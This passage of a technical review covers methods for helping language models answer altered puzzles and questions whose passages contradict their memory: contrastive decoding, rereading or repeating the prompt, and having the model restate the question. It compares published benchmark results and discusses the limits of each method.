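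None of the papers that introduced these rules reports results on memo-trap, so these are predictions from a simplified case. The NQ-Swap results offer some support, since CAD gained 28 points there and AdaCAD 11, as expected if AdaCAD could not reach many of the thresholds. Part of CAD's larger gain could also come from changes in the form of the answers.

A developer could set a minimum contrast. *AdaCAD* keeps α at 0.3 or higher for summaries, and the same floor would correct the proverb in the worked example. The effect on the agreement score depends on the model. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, even CAD with α = 0.25 lowered the score from 64.75 to 41.50 for Llama3-8B and from 86.00 to 73.50 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama2-13B lost less than 2 points, and Mistral-7B gained 1.

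### Whether the probabilities can show which source is right

Divergence shows only that the two predictions differ. Its value stays the same if P and Q are swapped, so a false passage that overrides a correct memory can produce the same divergence as a true passage that overrides a false one, and AdaCAD would amplify both.

A model's confidence gives some indication of whether its memory or the text is right. Confidence tends to be higher for facts that appeared often in the training data, and an irrelevant page can lower it. Jiang and colleagues compared four signals for telling correction from resistance. Checking whether the top token had changed did barely better than chance, while signals based on confidence did clearly better than those based on the size of the difference. Kim and colleagues tested whether their weight could separate questions the model could answer from memory but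 whose search result was unhelpful from questions it could not answer from memory but whose search result was good. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the weight at the first token scored between 0.73 and 0.80 for Llama2-7B. This comparison leaves out questions where the model's memory and the passage were both right or both unhelpful.

But confidence is a poor guide when the error comes from a strongly learned pattern. When a user asks for "Better late than" to end with "early", a model fails because it is extremely confident that "never" comes next. "Early" is also no truer an ending than "never".

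No rule that uses only the two predictions can avoid this problem. Suppose "never" leads "early" by 6 without some added text and by 1 with it. If the added text is a request for a quote ending in "early", the right output is "early". If it is an irrelevant web page that contains the word "early", the right output is "never". The numbers are the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same output in both and is wrong in one of them.

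Which source the model should follow also depends on what the user asked for. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a document that names David Nutter as the director of a film, while the model's answer from memory is Gus Trikonis. The correct answer is Nutter if the user asks for an answer based on the document, and Trikonis if the user asks the model to use its own knowledge.

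By this standard, the resistance scores in TriState-Bench reward the wrong behaviour. The models were instructed to use *only* the references, yet the test counted "Lyon" as an error when the reference gave Lyon as the capital. Many users would prefer the answer "Paris", perhaps with a note that the document is wrong. But a rule that scores well here by falling back on the model's memory will also tend to fall back on it when a user sets a hypothetical or asks what a particular document claims.

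Even when the prompt states which source to use, the other source can still lower a model's scores. In *Task Matters* (2025), models scored lower on tasks that called for the document alone when the document conflicted with their memory. They also scored lower on tasks that called for their own knowledge alone when a document contradicted it, and plausible documents lowered scores more than implausible ones.

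More recent work looks for better evidence about the passage. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for not separating how well a document supports an answer from the model's confidence in its next token. *Accept or Repair* (2026) aims to stop contrastive decoding from spoiling answers that the passage supports.

For altered questions, a developer may already have information that the model's probabilities don't provide. A program that assembles a prompt can usually distinguish the user's instruction from search results. It could apply a strong fixed contrast to the instruction, which the model should follow even when its training favors a different response, and a cautious adaptive contrast to the search results. This would not help with a puzzle sent as a single message.

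## Rereading: giving the model the question twice

Rereading means repeating the question word for word. It requires neither the model's logits nor a prompt divided into parts, so a user can apply it even to a puzzle sent as a single message.

Rereading gives the model a second copy of the question, while an instruction to "read carefully" still leaves it with only one. Rereading also differs from the method called Rephrase and Respond, in which the model writes its own version of the question. A model that restates an altered puzzle could return to the familiar wording, but a verbatim copy always keeps the altered word.

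### What a second copy changes

The argument for rereading starts from causal attention, which prevents each token from using information from later tokens. Suppose the question is "A crate holds 12 red apples and 9 green ones. Mia takes out 4 red apples and 2 green ones. How many green apples are left?" Only the 9 and the 2 matter here, but if the last sentence were about red apples, only the 12 and the 4 would. The model computes its vectors for all four numbers before it reaches that sentence, so those vectors can't reflect which numbers matter.

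When the question appears again, the model computes a new vector for every word, and each one can draw on the whole first copy. The vector for the second "9" can therefore include the information that the question is about green apples.

Rereading gives the model a second set of vectors for the question, computed with the whole question available, and more computation before the answer starts. It doesn't give the model access to new words, because the last token of a single prompt can already draw on every word before it.

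In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) built a method called RE2 on this argument. The prompt gives the question, then "Read the question again:", then the question a second time. A developer can add "Let's think step by step" at the end. They plotted attention weights in LLaMA-2 and found that tokens in the second copy put clear weight on words that came later in the question's first copy. So the model does make the new connections, but attention weights alone don't show that these improve the answer.

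*PARTREP* tests how well the second copy of a prompt works alone. After Qwen 2.5-3B processed a repeated prompt, the software deleted the first copy's stored vectors before the model answered. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 68.5% to 64.4%, below the 66.9% that the model scored without repetition. The model seems to use both copies, though the deletion also puts it in a situation it did not meet in training.

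### The results from 2023

Xu and colleagues report 112 experiments on 14 datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning, using models that are now several generations old. When davinci-003 answered without a chain of thought, RE2 raised its scores by an average of 3.8 points on arithmetic, 2.5 on commonsense and 1.9 on symbolic tasks. With a chain of thought, the gains were 2.2, 1.2 and 5.3 points.

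Individual results varied much more. In the table, the coin task is to determine whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, and the other tests are math word problems. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Test | Chain of thought | Question once | Question twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | yes | 49.73 | 56.71 |
| Llama-2-70B | AddSub | yes | 74.18 | 69.37 |
| davinci-003 | MultiArith | no | 31.33 | 42.33 |
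| ChatGPT | AQuA | no | 63.78 | 59.45 |
| ChatGPT | AQuA | yes | 55.51 | 59.45 |
| ChatGPT | Coin flip | yes | 88.80 | 95.20 |

Rereading improved ChatGPT's results in 71% of experiments, and most of the losses came when it wasn't told to think step by step. Xu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had seen some of these datasets with worked solutions during training. It often wrote out its working on them unprompted, and extra instructions may have disrupted that pattern. If so, rereading can disrupt a learned response, which hurt its results here but might help on an altered version of a familiar puzzle.

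Scores on GSM8K peaked when the prompt contained two or three copies of the question, then fell as more were added. Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the decline. Many copies may act as examples that lead the model to repeat the question instead of answering it. A prompt with many copies is also unlike the text the model saw in training.

The wording around the second copy mattered too. On GSM8K with a chain of thought, ChatGPT scored 78.77% with one copy of the question, 79.38% with a plain second copy and 80.59% when "Read the question again:" came before the second copy. Two thirds of the gain therefore appeared only with those four words, which add no information about the question. Part of RE2's benefit may come from the instruction rather than the repetition, although differences this small could also be chance.

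RE2 did not replicate well on other models. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried it in June 2024 on six models and 750 reasoning tasks that they had checked by hand. Only the two Llama 3 models improved significantly. The largest gain among the others, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, was 2 points. A fifth of the tasks were cognitive reflection tests, where a tempting answer is wrong, so this set came closer to altered puzzles than the original benchmarks did. (Vaugrante and colleagues also criticize the original work for using only 112 tasks, but 112 was the number of experiments.)

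### Repeating the whole prompt

In December 2025, Leviathan and colleagues reported much more consistent gains from a simpler method. They pasted the entire prompt twice, including any answer options and formatting instructions, with nothing between the copies. They tested seven models in February and March 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and told them not to reason before answering.

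Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences in 70 tests, split between improvements and declines. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gains did not come from length alone.

The largest gains came on two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the method's usefulness. In NameIndex, the model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. The question comes after the list, so only in the second copy can the model process each name with the requested position already available. In the other task, MiddleMatch, the model has to identify which item in a list of 40 stands between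 two given ones. Three copies often did much better than two on both tasks.

Multiple-choice questions also gained more when the options came before the question, because the model first processed the options without the question as context. These tests and the two list tasks make up half of the 70. The method therefore did best where the order of the prompt caused the difficulty. Many altered puzzles don't have that problem, since the model can detect the changed condition on first reading.

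Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no significant benefit from repeating only the question in reading-comprehension tasks. They tested five models with one, three and five copies of the question. The largest gain was 6 points, for Llama-3.1 answering without a passage. When there was a passage, the question came after it. The model could therefore already use the whole passage when processing the first copy of the question, and the extra copies did not make it process the passage again.

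But in another of their tests, putting the question both before and after the passage did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 56% on HotPotQA this way and 58% with the question only at the end. Repeating the question let the model use it while processing every word of the passage, which is the argued benefit of rereading, but this seems to matter little on ordinary reading comprehension.

The gains also shrink when the model reasons first. When Leviathan and colleagues asked their models to think step by step, repetition won 5 of 28 tests, lost 1 and tied 22. They expected this, because a model often starts its reasoning by repeating parts of the prompt. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-32B on five text benchmarks. A second copy added 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly and 0.7 when it could reason first.

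### Cost and side effects

A second copy of the question adds little waiting time, because a model processes prompt tokens in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. Leviathan and colleagues found no increase in answer length, and response times rose only for the Claude models on very long requests.

In *PARTREP*'s tests of Qwen 2.5-3B, repeating the full prompt doubled both the computation needed to process an average prompt and the number of tokens whose vectors the model had to keep in memory. Computation rises more steeply for long prompts because each token can attend to every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the attention computation. A prompt that fills more than half of the model's context window is too long to repeat in full.

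Repetition can also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it reduced the scores of two of the three small models that *PARTREP* covers. *PARTREP* introduces a method that repeats only the tokens hardest to predict from the preceding text. The method scores each token t by its information content, −log P(t | earlier tokens).

A small trained network estimates the scores partway through the first reading, because computing them exactly would require a full run of the model. The method then appends "Pay attention to these key tokens:" followed by the most surprising 15% of tokens, and the model continues. The table gives accuracy in percent.

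| Model and test | No repetition | Full repetition | PARTREP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, seven-test average | 66.9 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, MMLU | 62.5 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, MMLU | 54.1 | 54.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 4-E4B, MMLU | 74.0 | 72.9 | 75.8 |

PARTREP kept most of the average gain with about 60% of the memory and 79% of the computation of full repetition. But unlike full repetition, it needs access to the model's internal vectors, and a developer has to train the small network separately for each model.

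### Repeating an image with its question

The case for rereading is stronger when the question is about an image. Models usually receive the image first, so its vectors cannot depend on the question, and reasoning written later cannot change them. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the image and the question together, the average score over 12 benchmarks rose for all 12 models in their main test, including GPT-5.4 mini (from 70.9 to 72.6) and Gemini 3 Flash (from 84.1 to 85.2). With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the gain was about the same whether the model answered directly (1.3 points) or could reason first (1.4).

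They also tested whether the second image holds information from the question. They blocked the model's direct access to the original image and question when it answered, leaving it only the second image and a short cue. Across six models, this recovered 81% to 103% of the accuracy gained by having full access instead of the cue alone. The image contains none of the question's wording, so its vectors must have picked up information from the earlier question.

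Some models did equally well in this test when a blank image replaced the copy. The added positions can therefore serve as working space, so the benefit of a second copy may not come only from rereading. A repeated image can also cause confusion about position. Accuracy fell by 1.11 points on RefCOCOg, where the model has to locate an object from a description.

The optical-illusion problems in RoR-Bench would be a natural next test of rereading. A second copy of the image would let the model process the shaded diamonds after reading that the question concerns each diamond separately.

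### Why rereading may not help with altered questions

None of these papers tests rereading on memo-trap, swapped facts or altered puzzles, and such tests are hard to find elsewhere, so we don't know how much rereading helps on altered questions. Gains on ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute, because there the model's prior often supports the right answer and can work together with better encoding of the question, whereas the two conflict when the question is altered.

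Rereading looks most promising when a small word comes early and its importance becomes clear only later. In the boat problem from RoR-Bench, "drifting" appears before the question about the return trip. A second copy of the problem would let the model compute a new vector for "drifting" with the question already in context.

But a better vector will not change the answer if the model already encodes the word well and the prior outweighs it. In Jang and colleagues' tests on altered puzzles, most of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers came from attempts that did reflect the changed conditions. In the invented proverb example, where "never" had a logit of 6 and "early" had 4, a second copy of the question might raise "early" to 5. The odds for "never" would fall from about 7:1 to less than 3:1, but greedy decoding would still write "never".

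*The Riddle Riddle* offers some evidence that the prior matters more than word order. Nine models, all without extended reasoning, averaged 84.9% on well-known riddles and 50.7% on altered versions. When a model had memorized a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. Causal attention applies equally to famous and obscure riddles, so it does not explain this pattern by itself, though it could contribute if models encode the details of familiar text less thoroughly.

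A full second copy also repeats the words that trigger the habit. *PARTREP*'s approach might avoid some of this, because a changed word in a familiar text is often the surprising one. In the ants puzzle, it might repeat "clockwise" without the rest of the familiar description. A number such as the 15 in the chameleon puzzle would mean little without the word "purple", but the method can also repeat neighbouring words. If the alteration is a deletion, as in the locker puzzle, there would be no changed word to repeat.

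*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) suggests that familiar words in the prompt can do harm. It examined cases where a model should have replaced a wrong remembered answer with the one in a document. Llama2-7B failed 4 to 11 percentage points more often when its remembered answer also appeared somewhere in the text. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of repeating the answer, but it gives a reason to worry about repeating an entire altered puzzle.

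If a user pastes a Memo-trap prompt twice, the first "Better late than" is also followed by the second instruction instead of an ending. A base model that copies this pattern might write the instruction again after the second "Better late than." Xu and colleagues raise the same risk when they suggest that many copies lead a model to repeat the question. Putting the whole request in a sentence that ends with a question mark might prevent this repetition.

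### Why more copies may not be enough

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a case related to repeating the question many times, in which a prompt asks a question and then repeatedly states a particular answer. It proves that, for a standard type of model with an unlimited context window, the effect of the repetition approaches a limit that depends on the question and the model. The model's answer changes after a few repetitions in some cases and never changes in others.

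The effect levels off because attention takes a weighted average of the information in a prompt. Once the repeated statement has almost all the weight, another copy hardly changes the average. As a much simplified example, suppose the lead of "never" over "early" is the average of one value of 4 for the rest of the prompt and a fixed value for each copy of a statement that favors "early". If each copy has a value of −1, the first four copies reduce the lead to 1.5, 0.67, 0.25 and then 0, and the fifth reverses the answer. If each copy has a value of +1, the first three reduce the lead to 2.5, 2 and 1.75, but it always stays above 1, so no number of copies can reverse the answer, even though each one moves the model toward "early".

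Hu and colleagues tested six models of up to 7 billion parameters with as many as 1,000 repetitions, and the next-token probabilities eventually leveled off. Estimates based on the theory predicted whether an answer would change after 1,000 repetitions with an average accuracy of 80% to 86%, depending on the kind of change. Unlike a repeated claim, a repeated question doesn't name an answer to copy. But the averaging applies to any repeated block of text, so extra copies of an altered question may also stop having an effect while the model still gives its habitual answer.

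## Restating: having the model put the question in its own words

When a model restates a question before answering it, it can replace familiar wording, which rereading leaves in place. The new wording might make the changed condition more prominent, or make the question less similar to text the model has memorized. But the model that restates the question usually has the same prior as the model that answers it (often they are the same model), so the restatement can change the question back into the familiar problem.

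### Three ways to reword a prompt

*Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a one-step and a two-step method. The one-step prompt gives the question in quotation marks, followed by the instruction "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond." The model restates the question and answers it in a single reply.

In the two-step method, one model can rephrase the question for another. The first prompt contains the original question and an instruction to "rephrase and expand it to help you do better answering" while keeping all its information. The second prompt contains both versions and ends with "Use your answer for the rephrased question to answer the original question."

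Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, have the model rewrite the prompt without its misleading parts, then answer from the rewrite alone in a second run. (In psychology, "System 2" is slow, deliberate thinking.) To remove a user's opinions, they prompt the model to "extract the part that is unbiased and not their opinion" and to put the context and the question under separate headings. For math problems, they ask for "the part that is related and useful".

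The third method, from *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), uses a fixed template to reword the prompt. The template presents the passage as something a narrator said (Bob said, "...") and adds "in Bob's opinion" to the question. The model writes nothing before its answer, so its prior can't change the wording of the prompt.

| Method | What writes the new version | Original wording in the final prompt |
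|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, one step | The model, as part of its reply | Yes |
| Rephrase and Respond, two steps | The same model or another one | Yes, beside the new version |
| System 2 Attention | The model, in a separate run | No |
| Opinion-based prompt | A template | Yes, with a few words added |

If a restatement loses a detail, the model can still find it in the original, except with System 2 Attention.

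### Results on models from 2023

The table gives accuracy in percent. The ceiling for the trivia questions is the model's score when the prompt contained no opinion.

| Method and model | Test | Without | With | Ceiling | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond (one step), GPT-4 | Average of ten reasoning and knowledge tasks | 65.0 | 89.8 | 100 | 71% |
| System 2 Attention, LLaMA-2-70B-chat | Trivia questions with a user's opinion added | 62.8 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 91% |
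| Opinion-based prompt, text-davinci-003 | Swapped facts | 59.0 | 79.4 | 100 | 50% |
| Opinion-based prompt, Llama-2-7B-chat | Swapped facts | 50.8 | 74.6 | 100 | 48% |

Only the swapped-facts tests use prompts that contradict the model's memory. Zhou and colleagues replaced the answers in Natural Questions passages using the same procedure as NQ-Swap, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without a passage. In one passage about the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, they replaced "Lady Gaga" with "Bosco". With a plain prompt, text-davinci-003 still answered "Lady Gaga", but it answered "Bosco" when the question asked for Bob's opinion.

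Zhou and colleagues argue that a question about someone's opinion makes the model return to that person's words, because a remembered fact may not answer it. But just adding "based on the given text" to the question, without any narrator, raised text-davinci-003's score from 59.0% to 71.9%, which is 13 points of the 20-point gain. The template also seems a poor fit for an altered puzzle, because it would leave the familiar wording in place, and asking when two cars will meet "in Bob's opinion" doesn't make the model work out their directions.

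System 2 Attention deals with a different kind of misleading text. In its trivia test, the user adds a remark that suggests the right answer, suggests a wrong one or doubts the right one. In one example, the user asked which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and said they thought it was Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2-70B-chat agreed, but it answered Keanu Reeves after the rewrite removed the remark.

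When Weston and Sukhbaatar included the original prompt alongside the rewrite in the final run, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.5%, because the misleading remark was in the input again and still influenced the answer. With altered puzzles, keeping the original prevents the changed word from being lost, but it also keeps the wording that triggers the habit.

The gains from Rephrase and Respond are harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues attribute them to rephrasing, which removes ambiguity from the question. When they asked whether a celebrity was born "in an even day", GPT-4 scored 54.29%, apparently because "day" was ambiguous. After it rephrased the question to specify the day of the month, it scored 93.33%.

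Some of the improvement probably also comes from delaying the answer until the model has written down the relevant fact. In the published replies, when GPT-4 was asked without rephrasing whether Kanye West was born on an even day, it began with "No" and then gave his birthday as June 8, "which is an even day". With rephrasing, it gave the date before answering.

Similarly, when the model had to track a series of coin flips, one of GPT-4's rephrased questions stated that the first flip turns the coin from heads to tails, which is half of the solution. Accuracy on this task rose from 74.55% to 99.09%. This kind of gain depends on doing some of the work early, so it might not carry over to a puzzle where the model starts working on the wrong problem.

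### How a restatement can lose the change

Take RoR-Bench's altered car problem, in which the two cars drive away from each other and so never meet. Here are two invented restatements:

- "Two cars are 300 km apart. Each drives away from the other, one at 60 km/h and one at 70 km/h, so the gap grows by 130 km every hour. Will they ever meet, and if so, when?"
- "Two cars set out from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h. How many hours will it take them to meet?"

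The first restatement keeps the change and spells out its consequence. The second contains nothing false but omits the direction, and anyone who knows the standard exercise will assume that the cars approach each other. The model would then give the familiar answer, about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the two-step version of Rephrase and Respond, the final prompt would include an instruction to use that answer for the original question.

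Models sometimes change a question's meaning when they restate it. One of Deng and colleagues' questions begins "Yesterday was April 30, 2021" and asks for tomorrow's date, which is May 2. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, rephrased it as "If today is April 30, 2021", which makes the answer May 1. The error was probably more random than systematic, and GPT-4 restated the same question correctly.

A stronger model can still restate an altered problem as the well-known original. In the original Linda problem, a description makes Linda sound like a feminist, and many people wrongly judge "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" to be more probable than "bank teller". Malek and colleagues altered the problem to state that Linda is active in the movement. The options are now that she is a bank teller or active in the movement, and the second is certain. OpenAI's o1 first identified the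 question as a version of the well-known problem, then wrote out the two original options and chose "bank teller".

Another of Deng and colleagues' experiments shows why a model asked to rephrase a question can also end up correcting it. They gave GPT-4 four worked examples of joining the last letters of names, but the working in each example used the first letters. GPT-4 copied the faulty method and scored 52.27% on lists of four names. With rephrasing it scored 95.45%, and its rephrased examples had changed the first letters to last letters. The correction was right in this case, but an altered puzzle can also look like a mistake, and correcting it in the same way would restore the original puzzle.

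*PHANTOM RECALL* offers some evidence on how often models misreport a puzzle's conditions while solving it. It used GPT-4o to sort the errors in 50 solutions by five open models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Depending on the model, 18% to 22% of the faulty premises contained invented or distorted details of the puzzle's clues. These figures are rough because GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels only 71% of the time.

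### What a faithful restatement could achieve

Malek and colleagues' puzzles in unfamiliar settings give the best estimate of how much restating could help if it always preserved the alteration to the puzzle. The team moved 64 of its altered puzzles into new settings with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch clubs by the same rule.

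All nine models solved more of the altered puzzles in the new settings, by 5 to 19 percentage points. The table covers six of the models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

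Because the logic stayed the same, this is good evidence that the familiar wording causes some of the failures. But GPT-4o still failed nearly half of these trivial problems, so even perfect restatements would have closed only 28% of its gap to a score of 100. The new settings may not have hidden the original puzzles completely, since a puzzle in which any two different types turn into the third is still recognizable with football fans in it.

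These rewrites had advantages that an ordinary restatement would lack. Malek and colleagues gave the rewriting model, either o1 or a Gemini model, the solution along with the puzzle. They checked that the new version had the same answer, then asked the same model to solve it. If the model failed, they started again. If it succeeded, they checked the logic and edited the text where necessary. The scores therefore show what restating could achieve with reliable checks, and requiring the model to solve each rewritten puzzle may have made the set somewhat easier.

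The same scores give a rough idea of how faithful unchecked restatements would have to be. Suppose that the model answers from the restatement alone, as in System 2 Attention. Let *f* be the share of restatements that keep the change, *s* the model's accuracy on those, and *u* its accuracy on the altered puzzle without any restating. If the model always fails once the change is lost, its accuracy with restating is *f* × *s*, so restating helps only when:

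f > u / s

For GPT-4o, about 63% of the restatements (33/52) would have to keep the change, and for o3, 94% (75/80) would. If a model already handles altered puzzles fairly well, restating can improve its accuracy less, and a bad restatement can reduce it more.

In Malek and colleagues' procedure, 75% of the rewrites needed little or no editing, even though the rewriting model had the solution. That rate would be enough for GPT-4o but not for o3, although some of the larger edits may have fixed flaws other than a lost change. Rephrase and Respond might also gain less than these figures suggest, because the model is told to make the question clearer, not to give it a new setting, so much of the familiar wording could remain.

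### When the restatement begins with a famous name

Naming the type of problem, a common way to begin an answer, may be the riskiest kind of restating. In tests with optical illusions, Yan and colleagues noticed that three OpenAI models were much more likely than the Claude models to name the illusion an image came from, such as Mach bands or the checker-shadow illusion. The OpenAI models did better on the original questions and worse on the altered ones.

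| Model | Original image questions | Altered image questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 91.23 | 17.89 |
| o1 | 90.18 | 18.60 |
| GPT-4o | 87.02 | 14.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.15 | 38.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.54 | 33.68 |

Yan and colleagues call explicit summarizing a "double-edged sword" because it helps on the usual questions but may cause the model to miss key details. The comparison doesn't prove that naming the illusion caused the errors, because the models differ in many other ways. A model that recognizes an illusion more strongly might also both name it and give the usual answer. A fairer test would use one model, telling it to name the illusion on some trials and not to name it on others.

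Still, the pattern fits o1's answer to the altered Linda problem, in which o1 named the famous problem first and then gave the classic options. Once "the Linda problem" is in the text, the model's next words depend on what it has learned about that problem. Listing the conditions in the prompt would bring in less from memory.

### Stating the goal before the answer

More recently, Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, with 20 trials for each of six prompts. One prompt used STAR, a framework for preparing interview answers, to make the model write the situation, task, action and result in that order. The task line briefly restates what the user wants to achieve.

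| Added to the question | Trials in which the model chose "drive" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| An expert role | 0 of 20 |
| A role and facts about the user's car | 6 of 20 |
| A role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| A role, STAR and facts about the car | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and retrieved background | 20 of 20 |

The facts about the car, including that it was parked in the driveway, helped less than STAR did, even though STAR added no information about the user's situation. This fits the idea that the model already had the information it needed but did not use it before choosing an answer.

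The task line was mainly about the car in all 17 successful trials, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and about the person in the three failures, as in "Get yourself and your car to the car wash efficiently". Jo argues that this wording steers the rest of the reply. Alternatively, a model already inclined to recommend walking may be more likely to write about the person. A developer could separate the two explanations by writing the task line for the model and varying only whether it is about the car or the person.

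Jo used one question and one model, without a paired question to which "walk" is the right answer. Writing down the goal is also especially suited to exposing an unstated requirement, such as the need for the car. The altered car problem has the same goal as the original (find when the cars meet), and a task line could state it correctly without mentioning the direction.

The benefit may also disappear in longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that STAR scored 100% on its own but only 0% to 30% inside the prompt of a working interview-coaching product. It attributes the drop to several features of the longer prompt, including competing instructions and a rule to put the conclusion first. Such a rule defeats the purpose of restating because the model answers before it has written down the goal.

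### Making a restatement safer

A developer could ask the model to copy out the conditions before solving the problem, instead of describing the problem freely. For the two cars, the list would include "300 km apart" and "away from each other". A simple program could check that each copied phrase appears in the question and that the list includes every number. Listing should also help when a puzzle has been altered by deleting part of it. In the locker puzzle, the list would end after the second person and leave out the other 98. But listing wouldn't stop a model from dismissing a condition as a typo, as happened with the infertile rabbits.

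Formal notation is stricter. Put the first car at 0 and the second at 300 on a line, and let *t* be the time in hours. If the cars drive apart, they will meet when:

−60t = 300 + 70t

This gives t = −300/130, which is negative, so the cars never meet after they set out. If they drive toward each other, the equation is 60t = 300 − 70t, and t is about 2.3 hours. A program can solve either equation without influence from the familiar exercise. But the equations differ only in two signs, and the model still has to write them. If it writes the equation for the familiar problem, the program will return the answer to that problem.

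The notation makes errors easier to find, because a person can check two signs faster than a page of reasoning. It works better for problems about speeds and quantities than for riddles, which are often hard because of what a word means.

Comparing the question with the known original shows directly what has changed. Yan and colleagues came close to testing this when they added the original problem and its solution to the prompt as an example. Scores on the altered text problems rose for all nine models whose results they highlight, by an average of 5.2 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose only from 21.39 to 22.53. OpenAI's o3-mini gained the most, rising from 24.94 to 35.70, which recovered about 18% of the points it had lost between the original and altered problems.

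That is a small gain for a prompt that puts both versions side by side. One reason may be that the original was presented as an example, which models usually imitate. Instructing the model to list the differences first might work better. The prompt would still need a source for the original, and a model that recalls it from memory could mix up the two versions.

A different model can also restate the question. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions for Vicuna, Vicuna's accuracy on five ordinary tasks was between 4 and 5 points higher than with its own rephrasings. But a stronger model is not necessarily safer on altered puzzles, because it may know the original puzzle better and restate that instead. Two models trained on much the same web text are also likely to share this tendency.

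### Effects on ordinary questions

On ordinary questions, a model's tendency to substitute the usual meaning often helps. Most people who ask about an "even month" mean one whose number in the calendar is even. GPT-4 rephrased the question that way, and its accuracy on the task rose from 58.10% to 83.96%. GPT-3.5 wrongly restated the phrase as a month with an even number of days.

GPT-4 gained little when the question was already clear. On a test of common sense, its score rose from 84.09% to 85.45%, and one of the four alternative wordings of the instruction lowered it slightly. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna lost a little accuracy on questions about whether a sports sentence was plausible. GPT-3.5 also sometimes ended its new question with a request for more rephrasing, and then replied with another question instead of an answer. Deng and colleagues removed those requests before scoring.

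Repeated rephrasing did not prevent drift. GPT-4 usually settled on the right sense of "even day" by the third round, but it made the question longer each time and added facts from memory, such as that Abraham Lincoln was the sixteenth president. Those additions were true and harmless, but in an altered puzzle the model could add a condition from the original.

System 2 Attention can lose details that the user needs. In the Dogstar example, the rewritten question was only about who performs with the band. The words "American actor" survived because the model had also copied the old question into the context section. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off long texts, such as poems, when copying them. The method also removes helpful hints. When the user suggested the right answer, the model without the method did better than it did with no suggestion, and rewriting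 lost that advantage. Copying a long context also takes more compute, because the model has to generate it token by token.

When the passage was true, the opinion-based prompt only slightly reduced the share of text-davinci-003's answers that contained the right name, from 92.1% to 91.3%. Zhou and colleagues also tested questions whose retrieved documents might not contain the answer, with "I don't know" as one of the choices. When the documents didn't help, the prompt raised the share of "I don't know" answers from text-davinci-003 from 30.6% to 83.3%, and the model still answered every question that the documents settled. When Llama-2-7B-chat was given three worked examples, the opinion-based prompt raised its accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 69.4% to 87.8%, but lowered it on the answerable ones from 56.5% to 50.0%.

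## Warnings and worked examples that flag a possible alteration

When a model restates a question, it has to find the changed condition by itself. The prompt writer can help by adding solved examples or an instruction about how to read the question. Some of these are general reminders, while others place the original puzzle next to the altered one. A prompt that reveals more about the change should help more, but real users often don't know enough to write it.

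### What the prompts reveal

The table sorts these prompts by the information they give the model. All but the second come from experiments with altered puzzles, either those Yan and colleagues ran on RoR-Bench or those in *PHANTOM RECALL*. Yan and colleagues wrote their prompts in Chinese and supplied an English translation.

| Information given | Published wording | What the writer has to know |
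|---|---|---|
| The question is correct as written | The problems "are guaranteed to be correct"; "strictly follow the literal meaning of the problem" | That the question contains no mistakes |
| It may differ from a known puzzle | Quote every constraint "to confirm it's not dealing with a new variant" | That people sometimes alter puzzles |
| The model should add nothing | "NO assumptions about unstated information" | That the question is complete |
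| The original and its answer | "Here is an example:", followed by the original | Which puzzle the question came from |
| Other altered problems and their answers | The same introduction, followed by one or five altered problems | That the question may be a trick, and how similar tricks work |

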